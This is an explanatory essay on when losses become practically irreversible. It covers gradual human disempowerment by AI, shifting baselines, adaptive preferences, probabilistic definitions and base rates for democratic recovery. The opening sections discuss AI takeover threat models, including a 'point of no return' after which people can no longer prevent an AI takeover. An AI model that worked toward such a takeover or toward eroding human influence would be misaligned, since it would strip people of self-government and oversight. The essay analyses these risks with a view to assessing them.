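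Whether people would want this influence back may depend on why they valued it. The critic argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI served their interests better than human officials do. In that case, someone who valued influence only for its results might have lost nothing, but someone who valued self-government for its own sake would still have lost it.

### Whether people would resist

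Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, because they describe feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the earlier machine-breakers were.

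These cases are good evidence that people resist, but weaker evidence that they could win after losing their leverage. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the early revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters could put pressure on film studios because the studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of need. They also suppose that governments could use AI to strengthen their security forces and prevent a revolution. Jedlička thinks AI's investors, employees and suppliers might also form a powerful bloc to defend it.

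Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a better reason to doubt that the loss would be worldwide. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so they will probably adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways. A country where people kept their influence could later help people elsewhere regain theirs, much as the federal government eventually helped Black voters in Louisiana regain theirs. That would be less likely if the countries that relied most on AI became much stronger than the rest.

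### The point of no return

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people could deal with the problem as it emerged, because a slow process would give them time to understand it and they would have AI to help. This is reassuring only if they notice the problem while they can still act on it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that the date to worry about is when people lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover, rather than when the takeover happens. He calls the earlier date the point of no return, and it could come years before the takeover, while daily life still looks fairly normal.

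Suppose people's work accounts for 60% of an economy's output, that share shrinks by a tenth each year, and a general strike can force the government to change course only while the share is above 30%. Strikers would lose that power after about six and a half years. If most people became alarmed only when the share fell below 20%, they would be almost four years too late. If they became alarmed at 40%, they would still have more than two and a half years to act. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why even a slow loss is reversible only if warning signs appear before people's leverage runs out.

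*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lack realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough.

They represent people's present influence by $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. The chance of avoiding a permanent loss is a separate quantity,

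$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is the harmful process under assessment, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of influence, and the superscript $c$ means that this loss does not happen. People's current influence can differ widely from their chance of keeping or regaining it. For example, people in an occupied country may have almost no influence today but a good chance of regaining it because a strong ally is coming to help. In a democracy whose government is quietly dismantling the courts and the electoral commission, people may have a lot of influence but be close to losing it for good.

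Sienicki and Sienicki add that failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. If people still have no influence in 2060, an assessor should report that as a fact about 2060. Calling the loss permanent also requires explaining why every realistic route back would remain closed.

This is a useful discipline, but Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to measure either quantity. Their scale also doesn't specify how influence is divided among people. A country where a thousand owners decide everything could score high or low depending on whose influence the assessor counts, so we can't use the scale to settle the dispute about concentrated power.

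Their standard is also stricter than practical irreversibility, since it would not cover a loss of influence that people's great-grandchildren reversed after ninety years.

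## Forgetting the loss or coming to accept it

Later generations will try to reverse a loss only if they know that something is missing and want it back. If either condition is unmet, restoration can fail even when nobody opposes it. With a shifting baseline, people take the world they grew up in as normal, so they don't know that things used to be better. With an adaptive preference, people know about the earlier state or could easily find out, but they have stopped wanting it because they can't have it.

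Forgetting a loss and coming to accept it call for different remedies. Suppose a town's river has been too dirty to swim in since 1960. A teenager who assumes that rivers are always dirty may change her mind when she sees an old photograph of the bathing beach. Her grandfather learned to swim there, so he learns nothing new from the photograph. If he now says he never cared much for swimming, he may need a clean river, or at least a believable plan for one, before he reconsiders.

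### Shifting baselines

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the phrase "shifting baseline syndrome" in a 1995 essay. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measured change from the fish stocks that existed when they began their careers. Stocks had shrunk further by the time the next generation started work, and these smaller stocks became the new baseline. As a result, scientists underestimated the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

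For example, if a fish stock shrinks by 30% during each generation of scientists' careers, only 24% of it remains after four generations, though no scientist has seen it fall by more than 30%. If the fourth generation then restored the stock to its level at the start of their own careers, they would declare success with about 34% of the original fish.

Pauly thought old anecdotes could correct this, but fisheries scientists had no way to use them. In the 1920s, for example, a colleague's grandfather had complained about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, because nobody would buy the tuna. In a later essay for The Solutions Journal, Pauly extended the idea to how each generation judges the society around it. This wider claim has much less evidence behind it than the original one about fish.

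An old fisherman who says that the fish were bigger in his youth may be right, or he may just be nostalgic. In 2009, Sarah Papworth and colleagues therefore proposed two conditions for proving that a baseline has shifted. The environment must really have changed, and people's perceptions of the change must differ by age or experience. They also distinguished two forms of forgetting:

- In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about past conditions because older people haven't told them.
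- In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change come to believe that things were always as they are now.

An assessor can deal with generational amnesia by interviewing older people while they are still alive. Personal amnesia is harder to correct because the witnesses misremember the past.

### Tests of shifting baselines

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies, mostly of farmers, fishers and others who live off natural resources. Of the 64 measures of perception that showed a clear direction, 55 (86%) suggested that older people had higher baselines than younger ones. About half would be expected if age made no difference. Some gaps were large, as in an Italian study where the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

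The review is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it doesn't show how large the effect typically is, because Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result. Most of the studies also lacked precise data on past conditions, so older people may have remembered changes that never happened. Soga and Gaston think this is unlikely to matter much, since almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. None of the studies followed the same people over time.

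A shifted baseline matters for restoration only if it changes what people want. Lizzie Jones and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* by comparing what people in the UK believed about ten bird species with more than 50 years of survey data. According to a summary by NAEE, a British environmental education charity, younger and less experienced people were less aware that birds had declined and less likely to see a need to help once-common species such as the house sparrow.

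Professionals may be less vulnerable to shifting baselines. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* describes a similar test on managers of British nature reserves. Experience had no significant effect on how many birds they thought there were or should be, and a larger study would probably have found only a trivial effect. The managers may have relied on bird counts rather than memory.

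People can also misjudge a recovery. In the Chinese city of Harbin, the number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020 after the city cleaned up and restocked the river. Somebody who arrived in 2000 would have seen the number nearly double by 2020, but it was still about a fifth below its 1970s level.

In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,018 people about this river and a nearby new town. Most judged the trends in green space, water quality and fish correctly. How long people had known the area predicted their knowledge, but their age did not. A retired newcomer may therefore know less about what a place has lost than a 30-year-old who grew up there, so an assessor should look for people who have known the place for a long time, whatever their age.

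No study seems to have directly tested yet whether people who use AI forget how well they once worked without it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) mentions a year-long study in which cancer specialists gradually lost expertise after initial gains in productivity, but losing a skill is different from forgetting that one had it. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) hypothesizes that people who grew up with talking software start from a different idea of what separates persons from machines. Generational amnesia is easy to imagine in medicine, because a doctor who trains with AI from her first day has no earlier results of her own for comparison.

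### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

People's sense of what is normal can change within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted each county's weekly posts about weather and compared each week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981 to 1990.

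People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But after more than five straight years in which cold weeks were 3°C colder than the old average, people no longer found them remarkable. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

From this pattern, Moore and colleagues estimated the baseline that people use. It is a weighted average of temperatures from two to eight years earlier,

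$$B_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k T_{y-k}$$

where $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature $k$ years before year $y$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The years from two to four years back count most. If the temperature rises steadily by $r$ degrees a year, the gap between this year's temperature and the baseline is always $r\bar{k}$, where $\bar{k}$ is the weighted average of $k$. With warming of 0.05°C a year and an average of four years, every year seems just 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after eighty years have added 4°C. In simulations of a century with high emissions, an average of 26% of years would still seem cooler than normal.

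People hadn't adapted to the weather, however. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather and found that unusual heat and cold still made people more negative after five to ten years. People can therefore stop remarking on a change that still makes them worse off.

Someone may remember milder winters but no longer think them worth a post, so a lack of tweets doesn't show that people have forgotten. The results also cover only ordinary temperatures. People may remember floods and wildfires for longer, as the caution of Czech villagers after extreme floods suggests.

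### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to question the idea that a society does well if it gives people what they want. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference doesn't show that he is just as well off without them.

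Elster thought that people form such preferences without noticing. He contrasted this with character planning, in which they deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. A pianist who injures her hand may grieve for her career and then decide to put her energy into composing. She knows what she has lost and doesn't pretend that playing was worthless.

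People can also change their minds by learning. Someone who has lived in both a village and a city may prefer the city from experience, and she won't change back merely because a cottage becomes available. An adaptive preference is more likely to reverse once what was lost is available again.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea of adaptive preferences to argue against judging people's welfare by how satisfied they say they are. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

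Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable clean water but didn't see this as a wrong. After a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Part of the problem was a lack of information, as with a shifting baseline, because the women had known no other way of life. In practice, forgetting a loss and coming to accept it often overlap.

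The philosopher Serene Khader argued in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people use the label "adaptive preference" too freely. Suppose a widow gives up her share of the family's land because she will need her brothers' support. She may still want the land but judge, correctly, that she would lose too much by claiming it. To say that she has adapted her preferences insults her judgement and draws attention away from the real obstacle, that she has nobody else to rely on.

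Khader keeps the idea but limits it to preferences that people formed in bad conditions, that conflict with their basic well-being, and that they would probably give up if they could examine them and live in better conditions. This version is more useful for judging losses because it makes a testable prediction.

Her objection also means that an assessor can't treat silence as acceptance. People may have at least four reasons for not asking for something back:

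| Why nobody asks | Do they know what was lost? | What they would probably do if they could have it back |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted baseline | No | Want it after learning about it |
| Adaptive preference | Yes, or they could easily find out | Come to want it once it is within reach |
| Sensible choice under constraint | Yes | Accept it at once if it were safe to do so |
| Real change of mind | Yes | Turn it down, even after trying it again |

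### Whether a loss that nobody misses is over

More than a third of humanity can no longer see the Milky Way from home because of artificial light, according to a 2016 estimate by Fabio Falchi and colleagues. Suppose a town lost its view in 1960, hardly anyone remembers it, and nobody asks for darker streets. The town could get the view back fairly cheaply by changing its lamps and persuading its neighbours to do the same. Since nobody minds any more, the loss may be over. It may also have become complete, because nobody is left who would reverse it.

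The argument that the loss has ended is that a loss must be a loss to somebody, and the residents like their bright streets and would rather spend the money on something else. Insisting that they are missing something puts the tastes of dead people above those of the living. By the same reasoning, every abandoned custom would be a continuing loss.

The argument that the loss is complete starts from Elster's fox, which stops wanting the grapes because it can't reach them. If residents don't want a dark sky because they have never had one, their indifference results from the loss and isn't evidence that the loss was harmless. Otherwise a government could end any loss by closing the archives and waiting for the witnesses to die. The persistent effect of unusual temperatures on people's mood also suggests that some harms continue whether or not anyone connects them with the loss.

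The second answer is right as a forecast. Restoring the dark sky requires somebody with a motive, and here nobody has one, so the loss is practically irreversible for as long as that remains true, however cheap the lamps are. Whether the loss still matters to the residents is a separate question, and it depends on whether they would want the dark sky if they knew what it was like and could have it.

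John Stuart Mill suggested in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. To create such judges, the town could ask a random sample of residents how much they would pay for darker streets, take half of them to a dark valley for a few nights, and ask everyone again six months later. If those who went now want dark skies at a realistic price, their earlier indifference came mainly from not knowing what dark skies are like. If they enjoyed the trip but still prefer bright streets, the loss of the view, at least, has largely ended for them.

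The town should choose the travellers at random, because volunteers would probably like stars already. The delay gives the novelty time to wear off, and asking in private protects people who are afraid to disagree with their neighbours. The offer of darker streets has to be credible, because the trip alone may not shift an adaptive preference if residents still believe they are impossible.

One objection to this check is that a long enough trial might create a taste for almost anything, because people get used to what they have. A partial answer is to end the trial before asking people whether they want the thing back. Stockholm did this in 2006 with a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter and leave the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, which gave residents back some of the quieter streets that the city had lost. Most residents had opposed the charge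 beforehand, but in a referendum held after the trial had ended, about 53% of valid votes in the city were in favour.

Voters in the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums mostly rejected the charge. Trying something can correct a shifted baseline or an adaptive preference, but it doesn't remove a real conflict of interest.

If no example of the lost thing survives, people can only read or hear about it. An assessor should then put less weight on their indifference, because a description of a starry sky is a poor substitute for seeing one. Other things, such as living in a language, take too long to sample in a few nights.

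### Records, surviving examples and contact with other places

Records are the main protection against a shifting baseline because they can outlast every witness. In *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, Pauly (2016) showed photographs of anglers with their trophies at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. In the caption, he described the 1980s anglers as "still happy and proud". The ecologist Loren McClenachan used such photographs to estimate that the average trophy fish had shrunk from about 20 kilograms in the 1950s to 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

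The photographs are useful partly because they include people, whose height gives the scale. Written judgements are less reliable. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared written records of wet and dry years in northern China from 1470 to 1900 with tree-ring evidence. The two agreed better when the researchers judged each year's tree rings against a period of 20 to 40 years instead of the whole four centuries. The people who wrote the records had apparently judged the weather by what they had seen in their lifetimes.

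The improvement was modest, and tree rings are an imperfect guide to rainfall, but the problem is easy to see in the documents. According to a Chinese record from October 1746, the Tao River had risen more than in previous years, but a reader who doesn't know how high it had risen before learns little from this. People who keep records for later generations should therefore give quantities in fixed units and explain how they measured them. An agency that adopts a new reference state, as Canadian scientists did for northern cod, should also keep reporting results against the old one.

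Where nobody took measurements, interviews can supply some of the missing information. *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss* describes how researchers interviewed three generations in Morelia, Mexico, to reconstruct the history of the city's fireflies. However, Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009) includes a warning that individual and collective memories can become distorted over time, so nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

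Records also help only if people pay attention to them. Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about the environment often has a limited and short-lived effect. They consider restoring natural places, even small ones, the most direct remedy because it gives people their own memories. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from the British bird survey, in which knowledge and experience of nature helped younger people overcome the age gap.

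Being near a surviving or restored example may not be enough to keep people aware of what was lost. In Harbin, people who were interested in nature and spent longer on each visit knew more about the area's past, but direct contact with nature had no clear effect of its own. People who relied on state-run television for information knew less. One woman had wrongly learned from television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century.

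Surviving examples can also weaken adaptive preferences, because they show that what others have lost is still possible. People elsewhere can visit and copy a town that has kept its dark sky, or a hospital whose doctors still work well without AI. The residents or staff may also be able to teach them how to restore it.

But contact with a place that has more doesn't always make people demand more. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that East Germans who could watch West German television had been more satisfied with their own government than those who couldn't. Kern and Hainmueller thought the programmes made life under communism more bearable by offering an escape. People are more likely to want a lost thing back if they visit a place where they can try it and ask what it would cost to bring home than if they only see it on a screen.

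## Combining the criteria and telling slow recovery from none

Visiting a restored river may make someone want one like it at home, but restoration also takes money, know-how, authority and time. After examining each of these separately, an assessor still has to combine the findings into one verdict.

### Adding scores or requiring everything at once

Averaging the scores for each criterion can hide a shortfall that prevents recovery. Suppose a city wants to revive a closed organ-building workshop. It has a rich donor, eager backers and decades to spare, so an assessor gives it 95 out of 100 each for means, willing actors and time. But the last organ builder has died and left few notes, so surviving knowledge scores only 5. The average is 72.5, which looks promising even though the workshop can't build an organ.

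The average is misleading because restoration must meet all four requirements at once. If the scores are independent probabilities of meeting each requirement, the chance of meeting all four is their product, about 4%. A project with a 50% chance of meeting each requirement has only about a 6% chance overall, even though no single weakness stands out.

One failure prevents restoration only if nothing can substitute for what is missing. Hiroshima's residents did much of the rebuilding that the city's budget couldn't pay for, and American weapons engineers spent money and time to recover the lost process for making Fogbank. Suppose the city's donor would pay for experiments with a 60% chance of rediscovering the organ builder's methods. The chance of having the knowledge would then rise from 5% to 62%, and the chance of restoration from 4% to 53%. An assessor who finds a very low score should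 therefore look for possible substitutes before judging the loss practically irreversible.

Requirements are seldom independent, so it is safer to estimate them in order:

$$P(R) = P(A)\,P(M \mid A)\,P(K \mid A, M)\,P(F \mid A, M, K)$$

Here $R$ is restoration, $A$ means that an actor makes a serious attempt at it, $M$ that the actor finds the means, $K$ that people have or recover the knowledge, and $F$ that they finish in time. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, a government determined enough to start a restoration is more likely than most to find the money for it, so multiplying four estimates made independently would understate the odds.

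### How one weakness causes another

The requirements also affect one another over time. While people delay, experts retire and knowledge disappears. Having to rediscover it makes the work more expensive, which puts off people who might have paid for it.

Suppose the price of reviving a trade doubles every ten years because fewer and fewer teachers remain. The city council has a 10% chance of approving the project in the first year, and this yearly chance halves each time the price doubles. If the price had stayed the same, the council would almost certainly have approved the project within 50 years. With the rising price, the chance that it ever does so is only about 78%. If 30 years pass without approval, that chance falls to about 17%.

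In this example, nobody could name the year the trade became irrecoverable. The council never rejected it for good, and each year's delay made only a small difference.

These effects can also help recovery. A cheap trial may show that the old methods still work, which lowers the expected cost and attracts more backers.

### A definition based on probability

The working definition called a loss practically irreversible if the group is "very unlikely" to recover it. A more exact version, which is a synthesis of the criteria rather than a standard definition from the literature, replaces those words with a number. A loss is practically irreversible for a group $G$ over a period $T$ if the chance of restoration to a level $L$, given the effort that people will realistically make, is below a stated threshold $\theta$:

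$$P(\text{restoration to } L \text{ for } G \text{ within } T \mid \text{expected effort}) < \theta$$

The level $L$ defines what counts as restoration, and $T$ is the period that matters to the group. Cost, knowledge, actors who can carry out the restoration, and people's memory of the loss all affect the probability of restoration.

The group that bears the loss has the best claim to choose $L$ and $T$. The threshold is harder to set, because it should depend partly on the consequences of a wrong verdict. A reasonable default is 10%, the upper limit of what the IPCC calls "very unlikely".

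Interested parties will want to move the threshold. With a higher threshold, more losses count as practically irreversible, which suits a ministry that wants to stop paying for repairs and residents claiming compensation for a permanent loss. A developer who needs permission to drain a marsh would prefer a lower threshold, so that the damage counts as recoverable. It is therefore best to set the threshold before a dispute begins.

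An assessor should also publish the estimated probability, so that people who prefer a different threshold can apply it. A range, such as 5% to 15%, usually conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the range includes the threshold, the verdict is uncertain.

### Whether the verdict makes itself true

The definition depends on how much effort people will make, so it can be criticized as circular. If an official report predicts that nobody will restore something, people may believe it and not try, making the prediction come true.

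Something like this can happen when an elected leader undermines democracy. Somer and McCoy (2026) warn in *Alarm or Caution?* that voters may stay at home if they think they no longer live in a democracy. After a 2004 referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's opposition called the result fraudulent, then struggled to get its supporters to vote in that year's local elections. It boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, and Chávez's party then gained complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court. The opposition parties united in 2015 and won a legislative supermajority, so voting had not been pointless, although Venezuela did not return to democracy.

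False reassurance can also do damage. In 2010, Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to a referendum as a single package. Many pro-democracy voters judged the amendments one by one and supported the package because most were good. But a few made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists.

Assessors can partly answer the circularity objection by estimating the chance of restoration twice, once for the effort people will probably make and once for the greatest effort they could sustain. If the estimates are 3% and 5%, trying harder would make little difference. If they are 3% and 60%, the loss is practically irreversible mainly because people aren't going to try, and publishing both figures gives them a reason to reconsider.

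The objection still has some force when each person's effort depends on what others will do, as it probably did in the ruined centre of Hiroshima. A forecast that nobody will come back and a forecast that everybody will could then each prove accurate if people believed it. No single probability describes such a case, so the assessor has to state what the forecast assumes people expect.

### How often democracies recover

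Assessors usually start estimating these probabilities from a base rate, the share of similar past losses that people reversed. Some of the best data concern democracy. Experts working with the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute score countries' elections and political freedoms every year, and the institute combines the scores into an index from 0 to 1.

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used this index to study autocratization, a substantial and sustained decline in democracy. An episode begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, but counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when the score has hardly moved for five years. The researchers treat the decline as reversed if a rise of at least 0.10 begins within five years after it ends. They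 call the whole sequence a democratic turnaround, and later V-Dem publications call it a U-turn.

Between 1900 and 2022, 204 declines ended, and 98 of them (48%) became turnarounds. In 91 of the 98, the country's score ended higher than before the decline or within 0.10 of its old level. The average turnaround took nine years: 2.9 of decline, 2.4 at the bottom and 3.7 of improvement. In 93 of the 98, the country was an autocracy at the bottom, so the collapse of democracy doesn't rule out recovery.

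### What the 48% leaves out

The five-year rule excludes slow recoveries. Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 doesn't count because the improvement began six years after the decline ended. Ghana's democratization doesn't count either, because it began in 1992, too long after the 1981 coup. Nord and colleagues cite Chile under Pinochet and the Philippines under Marcos as durable autocracies, but both countries later became democracies again. The other 52% of declines are therefore a mix of slow recoveries and cases with no recovery.

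Nord and colleagues want to study recoveries that were reactions to the decline, and they argue that the link between decline and recovery weakens with time. That is a good reason for the rule, but the cause of a recovery doesn't matter to citizens who want free elections back. The rule also makes the average of nine years a poor guide to how long recovery can take.

The share of turnarounds is higher for declines since the mid-1990s, at 32 of 46, or 70%. This is probably too high, because a decline that reverses sharply counts as finished at once, while one that settles at a low level counts only after five quiet years. Another 40 declines were still under way in 2022, and if none of them became turnarounds, the share would be about 37%.

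In a January 2025 policy brief, V-Dem claimed that reversal becomes "close to impossible" once a decline has lasted ten years, with Bolivia as a possible exception. Hungary is now a test of this claim. Viktor Orbán lost an election in April 2026 after sixteen years as prime minister (Corrales and Stokes, 2026, *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*). His defeat shows that voters can still remove such a leader after ten years, but reversal also requires his successors to repair the institutions he weakened.

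Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr criticized the V-Dem results more broadly in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025). Of the 68 turnarounds that restored roughly the old level, 36 began and ended below 0.5 on the index, so the country was not a democracy at either point. The data also combine very different events. Restoring Dutch democracy after the German occupation ended was a different task from removing loyal judges whom an elected government appointed over ten years.

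Bianchi and colleagues then looked only at countries that returned to democracy. Most turnarounds before 1994 lasted at least five years. Only two later ones did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. The researchers report the later share as 10.5%, or two of 19, but their own counts suggest two of 16, since they list 21 cases and say that five were too recent to judge.

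The test was strict, however. A country failed if its score fell by more than 0.05 within five years, which is half the fall V-Dem requires to record a decline, so some of these failures may have been minor setbacks.

Zambia shows why the durability of a recovery matters. Nord and colleagues opened their 2024 paper with the country's recovery after voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zambia was backsliding again, although it still technically qualified as a U-turn.

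Other researchers have counted recoveries differently, with very different results:

| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrales and Stokes | 27 episodes since 1999 | The leader leaves and a successor stops or reverses the erosion | 56% |
| Nord and colleagues | 204 finished declines, 1900–2022 | Substantial improvement begins within five years | 48% |
| V-Dem | 99 declines that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | A U-turn after democracy breaks down | 46% |
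| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries since 1990 | Return to the original quality of democracy | 16% |
| Somer and McCoy | The same 25 countries | Return to that quality for more than five years | 4% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of restoration level and period, both of which the probabilistic definition also requires. The 4% is too low as a forecast because three of the four recoveries Somer and McCoy found were too recent to have lasted five years, and six more countries had only just begun to recover. The one lasting recovery, Sri Lanka's, is debatable. Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of how hard it is to rebuild institutions, because the president elected in 2015 to restore democracy tried to seize extra power in 2018.

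A fair starting estimate is that a country in democratic decline has about a 50% chance of beginning to recover soon. The chance of a full and lasting recovery from gradual erosion is probably much lower, but many of the relevant cases are too recent to give a reliable figure.

Assessors shouldn't apply these base rates to very different losses. A country that loses its democracy usually still has many citizens who want it back, and can copy working institutions from other countries. Someone assessing a forgotten craft should look at how often people have revived other forgotten crafts.

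### What years without recovery show

An assessor should start with a base rate and revise it as time passes without recovery. Suppose that 20% of losses of some kind never recover, while the rest recover at a constant rate of 5% a year. Out of 1,000 such losses, 200 never recover and 800 eventually do. After 20 years, about 294 of the 800 have yet to recover. Together with the 200 permanent losses, that makes 494, so a loss that hasn't recovered by then has about a 40% probability of never recovering. After 60 years, only about 40 of the 800 have yet to recover, and the probability is about 83%.

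This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If a share $p$ of losses never recover and the rest recover at a rate $\lambda$, the probability that a loss will never recover after $t$ years without recovery is

$$P(\text{never} \mid t) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\lambda t}}$$

The result depends heavily on how fast the recoverable losses recover:

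| Years without recovery | Others recover at 5% a year | Others recover at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 23% |
| 60 | 83% | 31% |
| 100 | 97% | 40% |

The recovery rate is usually unknown. Suppose 20% of losses never recover, 40% have a 5% chance of recovering each year, and 40% have a 1% chance. A loss that has not recovered after 60 years then has a 46% chance of never recovering and a 50% chance of being one of the slow ones. The 60 years nearly rule out a fast recovery but do little to distinguish a slow recovery from none.

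A loss can also be practically irreversible even if it would eventually recover. With the original figures, a loss that has lasted 60 years has about a 10.5% chance of recovering in the next 20. After a few more years without recovery, that chance would fall below a 10% threshold, and the loss would count as practically irreversible for someone who can wait only 20 years.

### When nobody has tried

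The calculation is badly misleading when recovery needs human effort and nobody has made any, because the 5% rate describes losses that people are working to reverse or that recover naturally. Without that effort, a recoverable loss looks exactly like an irrecoverable one, so after 60 years of neglect the probability that the loss can never recover is still 20%.

The remedy is to count years of serious effort instead of calendar years. If people worked on a restoration for only ten of the 60 years, the formula gives about 29% instead of 83%. Half-hearted attempts should count for less, as they do when the EPA reviews a failed groundwater cleanup. Calendar years are the right measure for a forest that regrows by itself.

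Sixty years without an attempt is still evidence about motive. If the yearly chance of an attempt is constant, and every value of that chance was equally plausible at the start, there is about a 25% chance that somebody will try in the next 20 years. Even if four out of five attempts succeeded in that time, the chance of restoration would be only about 20%, and it would be lower if interest had faded. The loss might then be practically irreversible because nobody will try, and the assessor should give that as the reason, not that restoration is too difficult.

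### Signs of slow progress

Since waiting is such weak evidence, an assessor also has to look at what is happening in the meantime.

| What to check | Slow recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference state | It shrinks when people measure it in fixed units | It stays the same, or shrinks only because somebody lowered the target |
| Cost of the remaining work | It falls as people finish parts of the job | It rises as fast as they work |
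| People able to do the work | More people qualify than retire | The same few experts grow older |
| Failed attempts | Each gets further or fails for a new reason | Each stops at the same obstacle |
| Changes of leadership | New leaders continue the work | The work stops when its founder leaves |

Progress matters most when it is on the weakest requirement. Successfully copying one old pipe would improve the organ workshop's prospects, while a second rich donor would hardly help. Progress also has to be fast enough for the people concerned. If a profession's skill has risen from 40 to 45 on some scale in ten years and the target is 80, reaching it will take another 70 years at that rate. The profession is recovering, but too slowly to benefit anyone now in it.

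Democratic turnarounds began after an average of 2.4 years at the bottom, so a year or two without progress is weak evidence of failure. Early gains may not last, since in six of Somer and McCoy's 25 countries democracy began to recover and then started to erode again.

Poland shows why an assessor should look past the most visible change. Voters removed the Law and Justice party from power in 2023, but judges it had appointed and a president allied with it obstructed the new government's reforms. A candidate backed by the party won the presidency in 2025. The makeup of the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down new laws, may therefore be a better guide to Poland's recovery than the result of the 2023 election.

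## Deciding while the verdict is uncertain

Watching Poland's Constitutional Tribunal for a few more years might settle whether the country is recovering, but governments often have to set budgets and pass laws before then. They have to act on an estimate too uncertain for a clear verdict, such as a 5% to 40% chance of restoration.

Decision-makers who don't yet know whether a loss is reversible can make two opposite mistakes. They may assume that an irreversible loss can be repaired, so they do too little to prevent it and later waste money on repairs that fail. They may also give up on a recoverable loss and stop the work that would have reversed it.

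### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a region's college for stonemasons has a 50% chance of closing unless the government spends 20 million to protect it. If it closes, trying to reopen it would cost 30 million, and if that failed, the region would also suffer a loss valued at 100 million. Officials who are sure they could reopen it expect inaction to cost 15 million, so they don't pay for protection. But if the attempt has a 40% chance of failing, inaction costs 35 million on average. Protection is worth paying for whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, so it can make sense even when the loss is probably recoverable.

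Once the college has closed, trying to reopen it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 30%. If the chance is 60%, officials should therefore pay to protect the college while it is open and to reopen it if it closes anyway.

More generally, an attempt that costs $C$ and would restore something worth $V$ is worthwhile when its chance of success is above $C/V$. A cheap attempt can be worthwhile even if the loss counts as practically irreversible. If the attempt cost only 5 million, a 6% chance of reopening the college would be enough.

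*Inferring extinctions III* (2017) applies similar reasoning to endangered species. It proposes that conservationists weigh the benefits and harms of listing a species as extinct when they set the probability of extinction required to list it. Listing an extinct species as living, for example, wastes conservation money and makes extinction rates look too low.

### A bird given up for extinct

If conservationists wrongly assume a species is extinct, they stop protecting it, and it may then die out. They call this the Romeo error, after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. The ornithologist Nigel Collar wrote about it in 1998, using the example of the Cebu flowerpecker, a small songbird found only on the Philippine island of Cebu.

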